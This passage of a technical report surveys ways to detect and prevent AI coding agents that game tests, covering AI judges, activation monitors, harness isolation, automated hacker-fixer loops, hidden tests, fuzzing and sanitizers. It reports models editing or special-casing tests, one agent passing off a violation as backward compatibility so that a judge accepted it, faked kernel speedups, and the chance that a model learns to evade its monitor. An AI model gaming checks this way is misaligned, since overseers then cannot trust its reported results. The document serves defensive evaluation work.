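The AI judges did best. The researchers tested several on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were exploits. GPT-5 missed two of the 12 and raised three false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 1%. Both misses and two of the false alarms were on coding problems with faulty tests, where people could also disagree about the verdict. With so few exploits, the differences between the better judges mean little. People checked only some of the submissions that raised no alarm, so there may be more misses. The judge's instructions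 listed the main kinds of exploit, so the experiment does not show how the judge would handle an unfamiliar one.

When exploits are rare, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate can still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose 1% of submissions are exploits and the judge catches 83% of them, about the same share as GPT-5. Among 10,000 submissions, it would correctly flag 83 and wrongly flag 99, and someone would have to check all 182.

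Judges also do worse on larger programs. Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a violation, so Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini could measure misses directly. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve many files, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

The judge missed some violations because the agent gave a plausible reason for them. One task asked the agent to stop Django from using outdated names for its database settings, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and described it as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

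### Comparing several attempts at once

A judge who sees one attempt at a time has nothing to compare it with when deciding what is normal. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, January 2026) tested whether comparison helps. Its benchmark contains 517 trajectories, which are records of an agent's conversation and actions during a task. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories on request, and three software engineers reviewed them. Of these, 268 contain exploits, from 54 categories, and 249 contain none.

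GPT-5.2, the best of the six models tested, scored 45% when it judged trajectories one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. Detection improved when a smaller share of the group contained exploits, because the exploits then stood out. The models had more trouble detecting exploits that required an understanding of the task than those visible in the form of the code.

These scores are not the percentage of exploits that GPT-5.2 caught, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. They are *macro F₁* scores. If P is the share of a detector's alarms that are right and R is the share of exploits it catches, then

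F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is the average of two figures, one calculated for exploits and one for honest trajectories. It falls with both misses and false alarms but does not show how many of each there were. Random guessing would score about 50% on the full set of 517, so 45% is very poor. The models did not see the list of categories beforehand, so this is a harder and more realistic test than *EvilGenie*'s of whether a judge can recognise an exploit nobody has described to it.

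### Monitoring a model from the inside

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) detect exploits from the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. They collected 173,561 trajectories from a small model, Qwen3-8B, as it worked on contest problems with up to three attempts each. It could edit the tests in only some runs. A GPT-5.4 judge labelled most trajectories, and simple rules labelled the rest. In a partly AI-assisted check of 305 trajectories, people agreed with 97% of the labels.

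The labels marked any attempt at a shortcut, whether or not it worked. For example, a model may delete one failing test and still fail another. When Jiang and colleagues trained detectors only on successful exploits, the detectors learned to classify failed attempts as honest work.

The finished monitor combines small classifiers applied to the model's internal numbers with a few simple features of the final files. It adds only eight milliseconds. On problems absent from its training data, it had an average AUC of 0.997, which means that it scored an exploit above an honest attempt at the same problem 99.7% of the time on average. AUC measures only ranking, and the number of false alarms depends on the score threshold the user chooses.

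The researchers also used the monitor during reinforcement learning, subtracting a penalty from the reward when the monitor detected a shortcut. The share of passing programs that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. This is a demanding test, because a model trained this way could learn to evade the monitor while still taking shortcuts.

The monitor's high AUC is weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar exploits, such as an unusual attack on a GPU harness. The test problems were new, but the same model solved them in the same two settings. Where it could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved doing so. The method also requires a model's internal numbers, which companies that sell access to their models do not normally give to customers.

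### Detection in live competitions

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a detector used in KernelBot's public contests for fast GPU kernels. The contests' evaluation code is public, so people and agents can study it for weaknesses. KernelGuard first checks each submission against fixed rules that experts wrote, and compares its speed with a conservative physical limit, like the one calculated in the previous section. An AI judge that can use tools then looks for other exploits. When the judge is highly confident of a new finding, KernelGuard turns it into another fixed rule, which costs less to run and is easier for people to inspect.

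Over 32 days and three contests for AMD processors, the rate of submissions with exploits fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998) after KernelGuard was introduced. The fall is large, but the comparison has no control group, and competitors may have stopped trying exploits or found ones that nobody recognised. The figures also don't show how many honest submissions KernelGuard rejected, or how many unfamiliar exploits were found by the judge, the part designed to catch them.

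### Keeping the verdict out of reach

Preventing these exploits starts with deciding what the submitted code may access. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels on Ascend AI processors, states as a principle that the evaluator must keep control of the measurement. The harness can run the submission in a separate process, send it copies of the inputs, and receive plain numbers back. It can then compare those numbers with the expected answers in its own process, where the submission cannot alter the comparison. Requiring plain numbers also rules out objects whose equality check always returns true. The harness should keep the expected answers out of the submission's process and time the run with an independent clock.

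Benchmarks combine such isolation with more specific measures. *SOL-ExecBench* runs submissions in separate processes, checks for interference with the timing code and copies the inputs between runs. To stop kernels from finding the answer in leftover memory, the harness in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) keeps the reference output until the comparison is finished, so the kernel cannot receive that block of memory. The harness also inspects the source code before compiling a kernel and rejects anything that replaces timing functions or evaluation code.

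Read-only tests are another partial measure. In ImpossibleBench, they stopped models from editing the tests but not from reading them and writing special cases for them. This restriction helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests prevented nearly all violations but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because the models lost useful information.

Instructions can greatly reduce how often models exploit the tests, but the effect varies by model and task. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 violated the specification more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told it to implement the function and leave the tests alone. When the prompt also told it to stop and report faulty tests, the rate fell to 1%, though o3's rate with the same prompt was still 33%. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting the model end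 a run by asking for human help reduced it further, to 9%, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

Ludwig and colleagues told their models to work out solutions independently, which reduced attempted shortcuts on the 300 public tasks to between 9.4% and 14.2% of runs. But they regard instructions as a supplement to isolation, because a model can ignore them.

### One agent attacks, another repairs

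Harness developers have mostly repaired weaknesses one at a time, after someone exploited them. In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues proposed to automate the search for weaknesses with three AI agents, which work in a loop:

1. A *hacker* tries to pass the checks without doing the task. If it fails three times, the loop stops.
2. A *fixer* reads the successful exploit and changes the checks to block it.
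3. A *solver* attempts the task honestly. If it no longer passes, the system discards the fixer's change.

The hacker could read the checking code, which the models under evaluation would not be able to see. On one KernelBench task, it exploited the fact that speedup is a ratio by slowing down the reference solution instead of speeding up its own, and the harness reported a speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the checking code did not find this exploit in 49 attempts. Fixers working on different tasks also shared their repairs, which helped because all KernelBench tasks use the same harness.

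The researchers ran the loop for about a day on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. They evaluated the repaired harness with attacks by the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on one task, multiplying two square matrices. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks with hints from published exploits and 49 without. An attack counted as successful if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12×.

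| Harness | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Loop without access to the checking code or shared repairs | 52% | 20% | 98% |
| Full loop, before correction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full loop, after correction | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The harness produced by the full loop blocked every attack, but it also blocked every legitimate kernel. To save time, the researchers had used KernelBench's reference solution in place of an AI solver. The reference never loads custom GPU code, so it kept passing after the fixers had blocked the usual way of loading such code. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the legitimate kernels it had rejected and had it relax two defences. One was a form of process isolation that had interfered with kernels that called Nvidia's mathematical library directly.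 The reference and submitted programs still ran in separate processes.

The 0% after correction applies to a fixed set of attacks. Zhong, Segal and colleagues generated the attacking kernels once and ran them against each version of the harness, so the attackers could not respond to the new defences. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of varied command-line work, the loop was less successful. It reduced the success rate of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%, and of attacks with hints from 50% to 39%. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a check that compared the program's intermediate calculations with a reference. The check blocked programs that falsely reported being finished, but it also rejected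 valid solutions that used a slightly different method.

Some tasks have no secure check. In one, the agent had to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the contents. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the fixer cannot write a check that distinguishes the two unless the harness can access the underlying disk.

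## Do hidden, random or additional tests catch more?

Even if the harness is secure, a faulty program can pass if its tests are too few or too similar. Testers can hide some of the tests, generate many more, check general properties of the output, compare several programs, or repeat the tests in another environment. These methods differ in whether they can expose overfitted code, harness exploits or platform exploits.

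### Hidden tests

Hidden tests mainly catch overfitted code. The version of `total` that stores the sums of the visible test lists will fail on almost any hidden list. But a program that ends the process early and reports success will also pass hidden tests if they run in the same harness. A platform exploit will pass too, because it gives right answers on the test machine even when the inputs are hidden. Hidden tests can also flag honest attempts, which made up 4 of the 14 programs they flagged in *EvilGenie*.

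Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, used held-out tests to study GPU kernels produced by an automated search. Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) wrote kernels for an Apple M1 Pro chip, on 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. In each round, a model received the current kernel and its results on about three settings, such as different problem sizes, and proposed a new version, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel on a setting the search had never used. Nobody told the models to cheat, and the task descriptions required kernels that worked for any setting.

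In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5% faster than the original on the search's own settings. In 16 of these (30%), the improvement did not carry over to the held-out setting. Two of the 16 kernels gave wrong answers there, ten were slower than the original, and four ran at about the same speed. Gallego describes four ways in which a kernel can be fitted to its tests:

- **Grade A (nine kernels):** The kernel is fast on the search's settings and slow on others. Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast path for polynomials of degree 2, the only degree in the search. The kernel was 8.14 times faster than the original for degree 2 but 10% slower for degree 3.
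- **Grade B (two kernels):** The kernel gives wrong answers in a part of the program that the search never ran. One Gemini kernel was 36.5 times faster during the search, but a constant it needed for the held-out setting was slightly wrong.
- **Grade C (four kernels, not among the 16):** The task description had accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and the kernel contained a branch written for it. These kernels passed the held-out test.
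- **Grade D (three kernels):** The kernel recognises no particular setting, but its method suits only the search's settings or data. One Gemini kernel that distributed numbers among buckets was 6.87 times faster when they were spread evenly. When most of them belonged in a few buckets, it was only 1.02 times faster.

The other two failures were harmless, because the original kernel already ran close to the hardware's limit on the held-out setting, leaving no room for a speedup. Gallego's 16 failures were 11 gamed kernels (grades A and B), 3 overfitted ones and 2 harmless cases.

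The 30% figure mostly reflects slow kernels. Only 2 of the 53 kernels gave wrong answers on the held-out setting, so a hidden test that checked only correctness would have passed the other 14 failures. "Gamed" is also a strong word for some of these failures, because engineers routinely write fast paths for common cases. One grade A kernel had no special branch. It was 2.1 times faster than the original during the search but took about three times as long on the held-out setting, where it used the same subroutine five times as often and ran out of the chip's fastest storage.

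Gallego used one chip and ran each combination of task and model once, so the rates are imprecise. An AI model assigned the grades, and a second AI grader agreed with it in 15 of 21 cases. When Gallego repeated the run that had produced the degree-2 fast path, the new kernel was again about 11% slower than the original on the held-out setting, but for a different reason.

### Hidden values that a model can guess

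To test the effect of the accidental disclosures, Gallego ran the three affected tasks again with and without the revealing text. Without it, the kernels no longer contained the branches that had depended on the disclosure. On one kernel, GPT-5.5's held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. But the number of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, going from seven of nine to eight of nine, because most of the others worked well without a special branch.

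On another task, GPT-5.5 prepared for the hidden value without being told it, because the value was a standard size in a published cryptographic scheme. Gallego concludes that a held-out check works only if its values are both undisclosed and hard to guess. A simple calculation shows why. If a program contains branches for L particular values, and no value has a probability above μ of being the hidden one, then the chance that the program has a branch for the hidden value is at most

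L · μ

Three branches can cover every value in a public list of three, but ten branches have a 1 in 10,000 chance of including a problem size drawn uniformly at random from 100,000 candidates. Two of Gallego's hidden sizes, 192 and 1,536, exposed kernels tuned for powers of two. Hiding test values doesn't prevent grade D failures, because kernels with those failures don't depend on recognising a value, so exposing them requires a different kind of data.

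Hidden tests also become less reliable each time someone uses their results to guide the search. Gallego gives a bound for this, using standard statistical arguments. Suppose that a score between 0 and 1 is the average over N randomly drawn test cases, and that the search has received k bits of feedback about it (one yes-or-no answer is one bit). Then, with at least 95% probability, the program's true score is no more than r below the measured score, where

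r = √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N )

The bound grows with k because each yes-or-no answer can double the number of programs the search might end up with. With 1,000 hidden test cases, r is about 0.07 after ten answers and 0.59 after 1,000 answers, at which point the measured score guarantees very little. This worst-case bound holds for any search strategy, and a typical search probably overfits less.

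### Larger generated test suites

Hand-written test suites are often small. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python tasks, averages 7.7 test inputs per task. EvalPlus (Liu and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to enlarge such suites automatically. According to *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026), a language model first writes typical inputs for the task. A program then varies them while keeping their types, for example by changing a number or shuffling a list. A reference solution can supply the expected outputs.

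The second stage is a form of fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. A fuzzer can find crashes without knowing the right answers, and with a reference solution, it can also find wrong answers. Valentin and colleagues warn that inputs written by a language model may favour programs written by the same model, so they started from the benchmark's own inputs.

Fuzzing is good at exposing overfitted code if it generates the kind of input on which the code fails. It does little against a program that controls the test harness, and it finds a platform exploit only if some input changes the conditions the program relies on.

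### Fuzzing GPU kernels

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) tested whether fuzzing would catch faults that a typical benchmark check misses. The experiment used 24 small programs, some of them CPU stand-ins for GPU kernels. Fifteen programs were correct. In each of the other nine, Sarkar planted a fault based on mistakes language models are known to make. All nine faulty programs passed a check that used one fixed input shape.

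Sarkar then varied the shapes, used both 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and compared the results with a reference calculated in 64-bit precision. This check flagged all nine faulty programs and passed all 15 correct ones. After Sarkar added one more program of each kind, the check flagged all 10 faulty programs and passed all 16 correct ones on each of five GPU types.

One planted fault shows why input shapes matter. A softmax kernel may process a row in blocks of fixed size. If the row does not fill the last block, the kernel must put −∞ in the spare places, because softmax turns −∞ into 0. The faulty kernel put 0 there, and since e⁰ = 1, each spare place added to the total. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it returns 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. With 256 numbers in a row there were no spare places, so the fault had no effect.

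These perfect scores do not measure how many real faults the method would catch, because the same person planted the faults and designed the tests. Even if the nine had been a random sample of real faults, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. The baseline, a fixed-shape check, also looks too weak. One faulty kernel omitted a factor of 0.5, doubling every output, an error that KernelBench's usual tolerances would normally reject. Sarkar explains that the fixed-shape check missed such faults because its tolerance was larger than the error.

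A companion study, Sarkar's *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs for the 26 programs, with eight runs per program:

| Inputs | Runs of faulty programs that failed | Runs of correct programs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including infinities | 99% | 94% |
| 5% of values replaced by zeros, infinities or invalid numbers | 94% | 73% |
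| Unusual shapes (sizes 1, 3 and 7) | 78% | 0% |
| 32-bit numbers only | 74% | 0% |
| 16-bit numbers only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixture of shapes | 71% | 0% |
| Regular shapes (sizes 128, 256 and 512) | 64% | 0% |

The false alarms with extreme values came from a fault in Sarkar's checker, which rejected any output that was not a valid number, even if the reference gave the same result. Correcting this may make extreme values much more useful.

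Overall, the unusual shapes caught 62 of 80 faulty runs and the mixture caught 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Unusual shapes exposed the two softmax faults in 100% and 62% of runs, while regular shapes never did. Five other faults showed up with every choice of inputs.

### A real fault that random inputs almost never expose

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, looked for faults that nobody had planted in 6,988 kernels from Sakana AI's archive. All had passed KernelBench's comparison with a reference solution on random inputs. Using a method that compares the formulas two programs compute, the researchers found that 600 (8.6%) were faulty. Many of the faulty kernels were near-duplicates, but the faults affected 68 of the 100 tasks.

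One kernel was supposed to add up 64 numbers, but its loop stopped one step early and left out half of them. The program then applied GELU, a function that is almost zero for strongly negative numbers. With KernelBench's random inputs, both the complete sum and the half sum were strongly negative, so GELU returned nearly zero for both. The error could exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the half sum was greater than about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, the half sum never exceeded −3.7, and the largest error was 0.0005.

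Running many more random tests of the same kind would therefore be a poor way to find this fault. Inputs that made the sums positive would reveal it quickly, but a tester would need a reason to try them. The chance of passing n tests is still (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single test exposes the fault, but p depends on how the inputs are generated. For KernelBench's generator, p was close to zero, even though the kernel gave wrong answers for a large class of permitted inputs.

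### Properties and relations between outputs

Property-based testing generates many inputs and checks whether each output has properties that every correct answer must have. A sorted list, for instance, must be in order and contain the same items as the original. GenProg's sorting program, which returned an empty list, satisfied the first property but would have failed the second. Such checks don't need a reference solution, and they can expose overfitted code and harness exploits that return an invalid result.

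Metamorphic testing checks how the output changes when the input changes in a known way. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a list should reverse the sign of its total. The version of `total` that skips negative numbers gives 3 for the list 3, −1, 0, 0, 0. After the signs are reversed, it gives 1 instead of −3, so the tester can detect the fault without knowing the correct total of either list.

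A program can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. A version of `total` that always returns 0 passes the sign test, because −0 = 0. Adding the same number to every entry of a row should not change its softmax, but the kernel that applied softmax to each piece of a row separately passes this test too, because the softmax of each piece is also unchanged. Checking that the outputs for the whole row add up to 1 exposes the error. Relations are therefore most useful alongside other properties or at least a few known answers.

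Testers can apply the same idea to a compiler by giving it two programs that should compute the same thing. *TENSURE* (2026) does this for compilers that handle sparse tensors (arrays that are mostly zeros). It generates a program and variants with the same meaning, then compares their outputs. If two versions run successfully but give different outputs, the compiler has probably produced wrong code without reporting an error. This matters because a fault in the platform can make even a correct program fail.

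### Measuring the strength of a test suite

Mutation testing measures how good the tests are. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing + with − or < with <=, and runs the test suite on each changed version, or *mutant*. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

where an equivalent mutant is one that behaves exactly like the original. Surviving mutants point to missing tests. In `total`, changing the loop to start at 1 instead of 0 skips the first number, so that mutant survives if every test list begins with 0.

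Changing `i < 5` to `i <= 5` produces the overrun from the first section. If the memory after the array always holds zero on the test machine, no test input of five numbers will kill this mutant. Someone might then mistake it for an equivalent mutant and exclude it from the score. A high mutation score is therefore good evidence against small mistakes that change the answer on the test machine, but weak evidence against platform exploits.

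Automatically generated mutants are also easier to catch than code found by searching for something that passes the tests. Rajan's audit is a harder version of the same test because it used a language model to try to write wrong patches that would pass. A suite that catches every simple mutant may still accept many of those patches.

### Can AI models write the tests that expose a fault?

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write tests that expose bugs in AI-generated code. The researchers collected 173 faulty programs that language models had written for 76 programming-contest problems. Each program passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. The researchers gave 12 models each problem with a faulty program, told them that the program contained a bug, and asked for a test that would expose it. A test counted only if its input was valid,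 the faulty program failed it, and a solution accepted by the contest site passed it.

On average, 86.4% of the inputs were valid, but only 61.3% of the tests exposed the fault, ranging from 26.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 79.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. The main difficulty was finding an input that made the faulty program give a wrong answer. The models did this in 63.8% of cases, and they nearly always predicted the correct output.

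When the models first had to classify the program as faulty or correct, they identified it as faulty 71.4% of the time, and the share of successful tests fell to 49.9%. All 173 programs were faulty, so a model that labelled every program faulty would have scored 100% on the classification, and the result does not show how often the models would have labelled a correct program faulty.

These results support adding AI-written tests to a suite. Someone still has to check each test against a trusted solution, because a wrong test can reject correct code, as most of the tests in Rajan's first attempt at repair did. Bansal and colleagues also found that models' later repairs were worse with a test that missed the fault than with no test. The models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But contest problems are short and have precise rules, so the same models would probably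 find it harder to expose faults in a large project.

### Comparing independently written programs

If no trusted solution exists, a tester can obtain several programs for the same task and compare them. If two programs disagree on an input that has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Valentin and colleagues turned this into a way of estimating errors. Let E be the probability that a program from a given model gives a wrong answer on a random input, and let I be the probability that two programs drawn independently from that model disagree. Then

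I ≤ 2E

Two programs can disagree on an input only if at least one of them is wrong, and the probability of that is at most 2E, where E is the model's error rate for the task. For example, if two programs disagree on 10% of inputs on average, the model's error rate must be at least 5%.

The researchers had 16 models from 2025 or earlier each write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks, then ran the programs on 1,000 fuzzed inputs. Among the tasks where a model made any errors, its programs gave differing outputs on 69% of those from the MBPP benchmark and 66% of those from HumanEval. With GPT-4o, adding programs helped more than adding inputs. On MBPP, two programs exposed errors in 40% of the affected tasks, and ten programs did so in 72%. Increasing the inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate only from 68% to 74%.

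Agreement was much less informative than disagreement. When all ten programs agreed on every comparison for a task, an average of 19% of their outputs on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval were wrong according to the reference solution. Some of these apparent errors may come from ambiguous task descriptions or mistakes in the reference, but a model can also make the same error repeatedly.

Valentin and colleagues state that the method has no false positives, which is true under their assumption that each input has exactly one correct output. If a specification allows several, such as a list in any order, two correct programs can return different outputs. The comparison must then ignore the permitted differences.

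The idea is much older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Suppose three programs each fail on 0.1% of inputs. If their failures are independent, at least two fail on only about 3 inputs in a million. But if a tenth of each program's failures occur on difficult inputs where all three fail, the majority vote fails on at least 100 inputs in a million.

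For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 versions of a program written separately from the same specification and ran a million tests on each. They found that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same test substantially more often than expected if the versions failed independently. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". They limited this conclusion to the problem they had studied.

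Supporters of N-version programming disputed how general this result was and argued that a better development process could keep shared errors rare. Butler and Finelli pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments cannot establish that separate versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to measure.

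Language models have revived interest in N-version programming because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, they make extra versions cheap to produce. Programs from one model are unlikely to be more independent than programs written by 27 people, because the model's programs all come from the same training. Using different models may help, although they often learn from much of the same public code.

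Comparing a program's outputs with those of other programs written for the same task can catch overfitted code if the other programs don't share its shortcut, particularly if their authors never saw the tests. It can also catch a harness exploit if a separate, secure program compares the outputs. It misses a platform exploit that gives the right answers on the machine where all the versions run.

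### Changing the environment

To expose a platform exploit, a tester can run the program on the same inputs i in two environments, e₀ and e₁, and compare the outputs f(i, e₀) and f(i, e₁). The environments might differ in compiler, optimisation level, processor or version of the supporting software. If the specification allows only one answer and the outputs differ, either the program relies on behaviour its platform does not guarantee or one of the platforms has a fault.

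This test is well suited to the faulty `total` function, because a different compiler setting can change what lies after the array, and the extra read may then add something other than zero. The tester compares the program with itself, so no reference solution is needed. John Regehr, who studies compilers, points out that dozens of independently written C compilers already exist. This removes much of the work of N-version programming, though he notes that the compilers' faults may not be independent either.

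Testers can also fill memory with random values before each run, or change the order in which a program's threads take turns. Some languages do something similar for every user by shuffling the order of hash-based sets. Sometimes an ordinary upgrade exposes the fault. Wafer's kernel crashed as soon as the engineers ran it on a newer version of AMD's software. Thompson planned to apply the same principle to hardware by testing circuits on chips from separate batches, at different temperatures.

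Results can differ between environments without indicating a fault. For example, compilers are allowed to use different integer sizes, and two GPUs may round a long sum differently. A tester needs to know which environments the program should support and how much variation its specification allows. If a search uses the results to choose programs, they are no longer independent evidence, because the search can adapt to those particular environments.

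Identical results on several machines are weaker evidence than they may appear. All five GPUs in Sarkar's experiment came from Nvidia, and three belonged to the same generation. If all five share a behaviour that Nvidia does not guarantee, a program that depends on it will pass on all of them. Even if the five had been a random sample of all permitted environments, a program that passed on all five could still fail in up to 45% of those environments, at 95% confidence. Most of the planted faults were also mistakes in arithmetic or in handling shapes, so there was little reason to expect the test results to differ between chips.

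The kernels that Biberstein and colleagues examined include a more realistic example. GPUs run threads in groups called warps, which have 32 threads on Nvidia chips. On older Nvidia chips, the threads in a warp moved in step, so programmers often had them exchange data without an explicit instruction to wait. Nvidia stopped guaranteeing this behaviour with the Volta generation in 2017, but threads on later chips still often stay in step. The researchers classified 80 of the 600 faulty kernels as depending on this kind of timing. All 80 had passed their tests, and if they had been run on several recent Nvidia GPUs, they could easily have given the right answer on every GPU.

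## Can sanitizers, debuggers and static analysers detect it?

The tests described so far check a program's output or its speed, so a kernel that gives the right answer on every available chip will pass them. Other tools check the operations a program performs to reach its answer. A *sanitizer* adds checks to a program that report certain forbidden operations when the program executes them. A *static analyser* examines the code without running it. Both can expose a platform exploit whose answers are all correct. They do little against overfitted code or harness exploits, because a version of `total` that looks up stored sums breaks no rule of C, and neither does one that ends the process and reports success.

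### How sanitizers check a running program

AddressSanitizer, which comes with the GCC and Clang compilers, checks for accesses to memory that the program is not allowed to use. It places a guard zone, a strip of memory that belongs to no variable, around each array. It also keeps a *shadow memory*, with one byte for every eight bytes of the program's memory. A shadow byte of 0 means the program may use all eight bytes, a number k from 1 to 7 means it may use only the first k, and a negative number means it may use none. Before each read or write, code added by the compiler looks up the shadow byte and stops the program with a report if the access is not allowed.

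The five integers in the `total` example occupy 20 bytes, so their shadow bytes are 0, 0 and 4. The faulty loop's last read, `a[5]`, covers the last four bytes of the third group of eight, where only the first four are allowed. AddressSanitizer therefore reports the overrun the first time the function runs, whatever the five numbers are and even if the extra value is zero.

AddressSanitizer checks whether an address is in use, but not whether it belongs to the variable the program was supposed to access. If the five numbers are the beginning of a longer array, `a[5]` is a valid address and AddressSanitizer reports nothing. It can also miss an index so far out of range that the address is past the guard zone and inside another variable.

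MemorySanitizer, a Clang tool, tracks which memory the program has initialized. Values copied or calculated from uninitialized memory also count as uninitialized. The tool reports an error when the program's behaviour depends on such a value, for example in choosing a branch. This would help detect the GenProg patches that removed the code initializing a variable. Every library the program uses must also be compiled with MemorySanitizer, because otherwise the tool misses initialization done inside the library and raises false alarms.

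UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer adds checks before individual operations. For example, before adding two signed integers, it checks that the result will fit in its type. It also checks for division by zero and the use of null pointers. It can check an array index only if the array's length is available. C passes an array to a function as a bare address, so inside `total` the tool generally has no length to compare the index with and misses the overrun.

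ThreadSanitizer checks for *data races*, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing enforces the order of the accesses. The tool records recent accesses along with the locks and signals that put threads in order. It can report a race even if the threads happened to run in a harmless order, but both accesses must take place during the run. It stores only a few accesses to each location, so it can also miss a race if many other accesses to that location come between the two.

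Valgrind translates a program's machine code as it runs and adds checks to the translation, so the user does not need to recompile the program. Its main tool, Memcheck, tracks which memory is in use and which has been given a value. Machine code does not show where one local variable ends and the next begins, so if the five numbers are in a local variable, Memcheck cannot tell that `a[5]` is outside the array. Memcheck often makes a program ten or more times slower, while AddressSanitizer roughly doubles the running time.

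A clean report from one of these tools covers only the operations the program executed and the faults the tool looks for. For example, the first section's program writes to an array position chosen by the user, and AddressSanitizer reports nothing if the tests use only valid positions. Fuzzing can help by running more of the code on more unusual inputs. AddressSanitizer, MemorySanitizer and ThreadSanitizer cannot share a build, so a thorough check needs several builds and runs.

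### What a debugger shows

A debugger lets a programmer pause a program, run it one step at a time and look at its variables. In the faulty `total`, it would show the loop running with `i` equal to 5 and the sum staying the same. It would not report an error, because it only displays the program's state. The programmer has to be watching at that moment and know that 5 is out of range. People usually start a debugger because something has gone wrong, so they have no reason to start one when an exploit passes its tests.

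A debugger can also change the conditions that an exploit relies on. Programmers usually turn off compiler optimisation before debugging, which changes where variables are stored in memory. On Linux, the common debugger GDB turns off the random placement of programs in memory by default, so leftover values may be the same on every run. Pausing one thread changes the order in which threads reach shared data. A fault may therefore disappear under the debugger or appear only there, much as some of Layzell's circuits worked only with his oscilloscope attached.

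### An overflow check that the compiler deletes

Some undefined behaviour is hard to find with a debugger because the debugging build works. Suppose a programmer wants to know whether it is safe to add 1 to a number:

```c
int has_room(int x) {
    if (x + 1 < x)
        return 0;
    return 1;
}
```

The largest value of a 32-bit signed integer is 2,147,483,647. On most machines, adding 1 to it gives −2,147,483,648, which is smaller. In an unoptimised build, the function therefore typically returns 0 for 2,147,483,647 and 1 for all other values, as the programmer intended.

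An optimising compiler may delete the check. Signed overflow is undefined, so the compiler only has to handle values of `x` for which `x + 1` fits. For all of these, `x + 1` is greater than `x`, so the condition is never true and the function can always return 1. Both builds comply with the standard. The correct test, `if (x == INT_MAX)`, compares `x` with the largest `int` value before adding.

UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports the overflow only if a test calls the function with that one value. A million random 32-bit inputs have about a 0.02% chance of including it, but an experienced tester would try it deliberately.

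Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe such deletions as legal optimisations, not compiler bugs. One example, from an emulator of Intel's processors, multiplies 60,000 by 60,000. The product, 3.6 billion, is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. The overflow is undefined even if the program stores the two numbers in an unsigned 16-bit type, because C converts such small types to ordinary signed integers before multiplying them. Programmers may not expect this, since unsigned arithmetic in C wraps round by definition.

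Deleted checks have caused security holes. In 2009, a Linux network driver read data through a pointer before checking whether it was null. Because reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour, GCC removed the check, which gave attackers a way to take control of the system.

*Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues, 2013) presents STACK, a static checker that finds code a compiler might delete because it assumes the program never performs an undefined operation. STACK checks whether each piece of code could be deleted, first without this assumption and then with it. If the code can be deleted only with the assumption, STACK reports it as unstable.

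Let R(x) be the condition for reaching a piece of code with input x, and let U(x) be the condition for performing an undefined operation. Simplified, STACK reports the code if

R(x) is true for some x, but "R(x) and not U(x)" is true for no x

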